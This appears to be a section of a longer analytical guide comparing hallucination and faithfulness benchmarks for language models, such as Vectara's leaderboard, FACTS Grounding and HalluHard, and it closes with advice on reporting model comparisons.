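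The detector flagged 3.3 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so false alarms can't have affected more than 3.3 per cent of them, but there is no similar limit on the hallucinations it missed. For Gemini 3 Pro, false alarms could in principle account for much of the 13.6 per cent flagged, for instance if the model rewords the source more freely and the detector tends to flag paraphrases wrongly. Hand labels on a few hundred summaries from each model would settle the question.

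Vectara also sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and promotes both at the end of its announcement. High rates on its leaderboard are good for that business. This interest doesn't obviously favour any one model developer, so it casts more doubt on the overall level of the rates than on the ranking of the models. Because the articles are private, developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check the detector's verdicts.

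Tamber and colleagues run a second leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the judge model that is given hand-labelled summaries of the same article. Some of the same model families score differently on it. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate of twelve selected models, at 6.26 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 at 9.78. GPT-4o had 15.85 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B had 20.74. All twelve percentages fit a test of 511 responses per model, which would make the gap between the two Gemini models two responses. The gap between the Gemini models and Qwen is far too large to be chance.

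### FACTS Grounding

A model can score well on Vectara's leaderboard by writing cautious summaries that contain little information. Cheng and colleagues designed FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark of long answers about a supplied document, to prevent that. People wrote the requests, which ask the model to answer questions about a document, summarise it or rewrite it, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, and each prompt tells the model to rely on the document alone. The writers avoided tasks that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics, so that a low score would not simply reflect weak reasoning.

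Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check whether the response is fully grounded. A single ungrounded claim fails the whole response, but sentences that need no support, such as greetings, don't count against it. The judges also check whether the response adequately addresses the request, and an evasive response counts as inaccurate even if the document fully supports it. The final score is the average of the two judges' results.

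These are some of the scores from December 2025, with their 95 per cent margins.

| Model | Grounding score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |

On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the next three models, which were effectively tied. Headlines about FACTS tend to report the overall score, which averages Grounding with tests of image questions, memory and web search. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, mainly because it recalled far more facts and searched better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those abilities don't help much when the task is to stick to a document.

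Although the top models come from the same two families as the judges, judges favouring their own families can't be the main influence on the ranking, because GPT-5.1 and o3 also come from OpenAI and scored far lower. GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points below GPT-5, which is odd enough that anyone relying on that gap should first check whether the two ran with comparable reasoning settings.

If every response had 20 claims and no response failed for evasiveness, o3's score of 36.2 would correspond to an error in about 5 per cent of claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to about 1.5 per cent. o3's score therefore doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of what it wrote was unsupported. The real per-claim rates are probably even lower than these estimates, because some responses must have failed for not answering the request, though the combined score doesn't show how many.

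Changing the judges changed the scores substantially. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3, about 14 and 15 points above their scores in the table. The higher scores most likely come from the first version of the benchmark, which used the same requests but older and more lenient judges. The model builds may also differ. Most of the drop from 87.8 to 74.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore probably due to stricter judging rather than a decline in the model.

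By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the Grounding column with 76.17 per cent, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in December, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. The top score had hardly changed, although several new models had appeared.

### HalluHard and longer conversations

Both boards test single responses. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model then looked up the source, read the full text where it could, and counted the claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. One response cited a real paper on the SimpleQA question set but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper required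 answers that would not change over time.

| Model | Average hallucination rate (%) | With web search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These rates are alarming, but they don't measure faithfulness to a supplied text. The model has to remember both the fact and its source or, if it has web search, find a suitable source and report it accurately. Fan and colleagues chose not to supply a text because, they argue, tests that do so also measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only that text. Obeying that instruction is most of what the library's assistant has to do, so a rate of 30 per cent on HalluHard doesn't indicate how often it would misstate the notice.

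The averages also mix units, so they have no clear meaning and the separate figures are more informative. The rates for law, medicine and research are per claim, while the rate for programming is per response, because the judge could not assess a line of code without seeing the rest. On research questions, web search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but the cited source still did not support 51.6 per cent of the claims. For Claude Opus 4.5, that second figure was 29.5 per cent. Some of Claude's advantage may come from citing sources that it could read, since it cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open.

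To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues judged at most five randomly chosen claims per response. They say this also stops a model from gaining by making fewer claims, but it does so only partly. Although sampling gives a long response no more weight than a five-claim one, a model that makes five safe claims will still get a better rate than one that makes the same five and adds ten risky ones. Correcting for that would require a measure of completeness.

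The judge agreed with two postgraduate annotators on 87.9 per cent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent. The annotators labelled only ten responses, containing about 120 claims, which took them around ten hours.

HalluHard reports results by turn, which reveals trends that an average over turns would hide. In the three fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first turn reappeared later. In programming the rates fell, probably because users move from "build this" to "fix this line", which leaves less room for invention.

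Models are also hard to compare in live conversation when a language model plays the user. It writes each follow-up question in response to the conversation so far, so the tested models face different questions from the second turn onwards. A model that gives rich answers may get harder questions. Evaluators can avoid this by giving every model the same fixed transcript and asking only for the next turn, but then they can't see how a model copes with its own mistakes. Running a small test of each kind would address both problems.

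### Human summaries as a yardstick

Ranking models doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. One way to find out is to evaluate human summaries in the same way. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Their five datasets included very long documents, sets of several documents, multimedia material and legal texts in 24 languages. Three crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked the six summaries, one human and five from models, without knowing the source of each.

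Crowdworkers ranked the human summary above a given model's 66 to 90 per cent of the time. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude for coherence. When the five models acted as judges, none marking its own summaries, they preferred the human summaries slightly more often than the crowdworkers had. The result also held with different prompts and sampling temperatures.

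This contradicts several earlier studies that Liu and colleagues cite. Pu and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred model summaries, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models summarised news about as well as professional freelancers. Tam and colleagues found model summaries more consistent with the source than human ones.

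Surprisingly, the models of 2026 did worse than human writers, whom much weaker models had matched or beaten in earlier studies. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the earlier studies asked for a single overall preference, which rewards fluent writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own crowdworkers also ranked the summaries by overall quality and still preferred the human ones. Rating informativeness and faithfulness as well may have made them read more carefully. Another likely reason is that human summaries vary widely, from hurried captions to specialists' digests, and the ones in these datasets take more work to write than a short news summary.

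Their second explanation is that source-only checks penalise people for adding useful background. But this penalty put human summaries below the models' average only in the dataset whose instructions invited explanations. In the other four datasets, human summaries scored above the models' average even under source-only checks.

When Liu and colleagues checked claims against outside knowledge instead, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on scales from 0 to 1. Those scores measure factuality rather than faithfulness, and they may slightly overstate how factual the human summaries are. If a human summary is already on the web, a checker that searches for evidence could find the summary itself, or text based on it. Newly written human summaries would avoid this problem. The researchers commissioned some for the crowdworkers' ratings, and the human lead grew on every dataset.

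The study is good evidence that careful human writers still beat current models on difficult summaries, but it doesn't show that a person with four minutes per document would do so too.

### Why the rankings disagree

Within a few weeks, Gemini 3 Pro ranked outside the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard and tied for second on FACTS Grounding. The difference is less surprising given how the two tests are designed.

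| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One article | One document, with a specific request | Whatever the model cites |
| Unit | Summary | Response | Claim, or whole response for code |
| Refusals | Left out, with the answer rate published | Failures, if the request goes unanswered | Mostly drop out, as they contain no claims |
| Penalty for saying too little | None | Evasive responses fail | None |
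| Judge | Vectara's detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini with web search |

A model that answers briefly and cautiously scores better on Vectara's leaderboard but risks disqualification on FACTS, while one that explains itself at length risks a lower score on Vectara's. Both leaderboards are valid, but the one whose task is closer to a buyer's own is more useful to that buyer.

Other rankings also test abilities that a source-bound assistant doesn't need, such as recalling facts, so a model that knows more can rank higher without being more faithful to a document. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tested 37 models for both factual errors and consistency with the context. It ranked GPT-5 with thinking first, although the GPT-5 family exceeded 10 per cent on Vectara's new leaderboard.

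### Does reasoning make models less faithful?

Vectara's results led to a popular claim that models which reason before they answer hallucinate more. Reasoning models do tend to have higher hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard, but they also differ from the other models in size, training and how much they write, so the results can't show that reasoning is the cause.

The other rankings do not consistently support this. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came first and second to last of 15, respectively. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, scored lower than most of the reasoning models. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, both Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 took the top three places among the models shown.

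Running the same model with different amounts of reasoning gives better evidence. Fan and colleagues did this on HalluHard's legal questions, without web search. The figures are the percentages of claims hallucinated.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | – |
| Low | 28.8 | 46.2 |
| Medium | 33.5 | 44.7 |
| High | 25.7 | 44.8 |

Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but more reasoning made no consistent difference to GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions were almost level across all four fields, at 76.8 and 75.8 per cent. GPT-5.2 also cited more sources as its reasoning effort increased, from 647 to 920 different references, so a per-response rate might have shown a smaller benefit or none.

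This contradicts the popular claim, but the evidence comes from questions that models answered largely from memory. The closest same-model comparison with a supplied source is PFaithBench, where thinking made most models more likely to answer when the source lacked the answer. Zhou and colleagues compared similar models on conversation summaries and found that reasoning improved completeness but left faithfulness about the same.

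Reasoning often seems to make a model less likely to say that the answer isn't in the supplied text, but apparently nobody has shown that it increases the share of unsupported claims in ordinary summaries. A direct test would take few resources. It would run one model with reasoning on and off, on the same articles with the same word limit, and count both the unsupported claims and the summaries that contain at least one. If the share of summaries with an unsupported claim rose but the share of unsupported claims didn't, the model would just be writing more.

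### Reporting a comparison

Anyone who publishes a comparison should give readers enough to repeat it and to see what the ranking depends on:

- The exact version of each model, the date of the test, the full prompt and the reasoning setting.
- The number, length and origin of the sources, and whether developers could have trained on them. Results for short and long sources should appear separately.
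- The word limit, and the average number of words and claims that each model actually wrote.
- Unsupported claims per claim and per response, with completeness beside them.
- Refusals, divided into those where the source had the answer and those where it didn't, and error rates on the requests that every model answered.
- The checker's version and threshold, its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on each model's responses, and any commercial interest its maker has in the result.
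- An interval for the difference between models, calculated from paired results. Claims from one conversation tend to share errors, so the calculation should treat the conversation as the unit.
- For dialogue, results by turn, and whether the models answered fixed transcripts or held their own conversations.
- A sample of responses with their verdicts, including some that the checker passed.

For the library, the main result might read: "On 320 questions that the notices answer, model A made an unsupported claim in 29 replies and model B in 19, including 14 questions where both did. The difference is 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.8). A's replies averaged 61 words and B's 38, and B left out a key fact twice as often as A."
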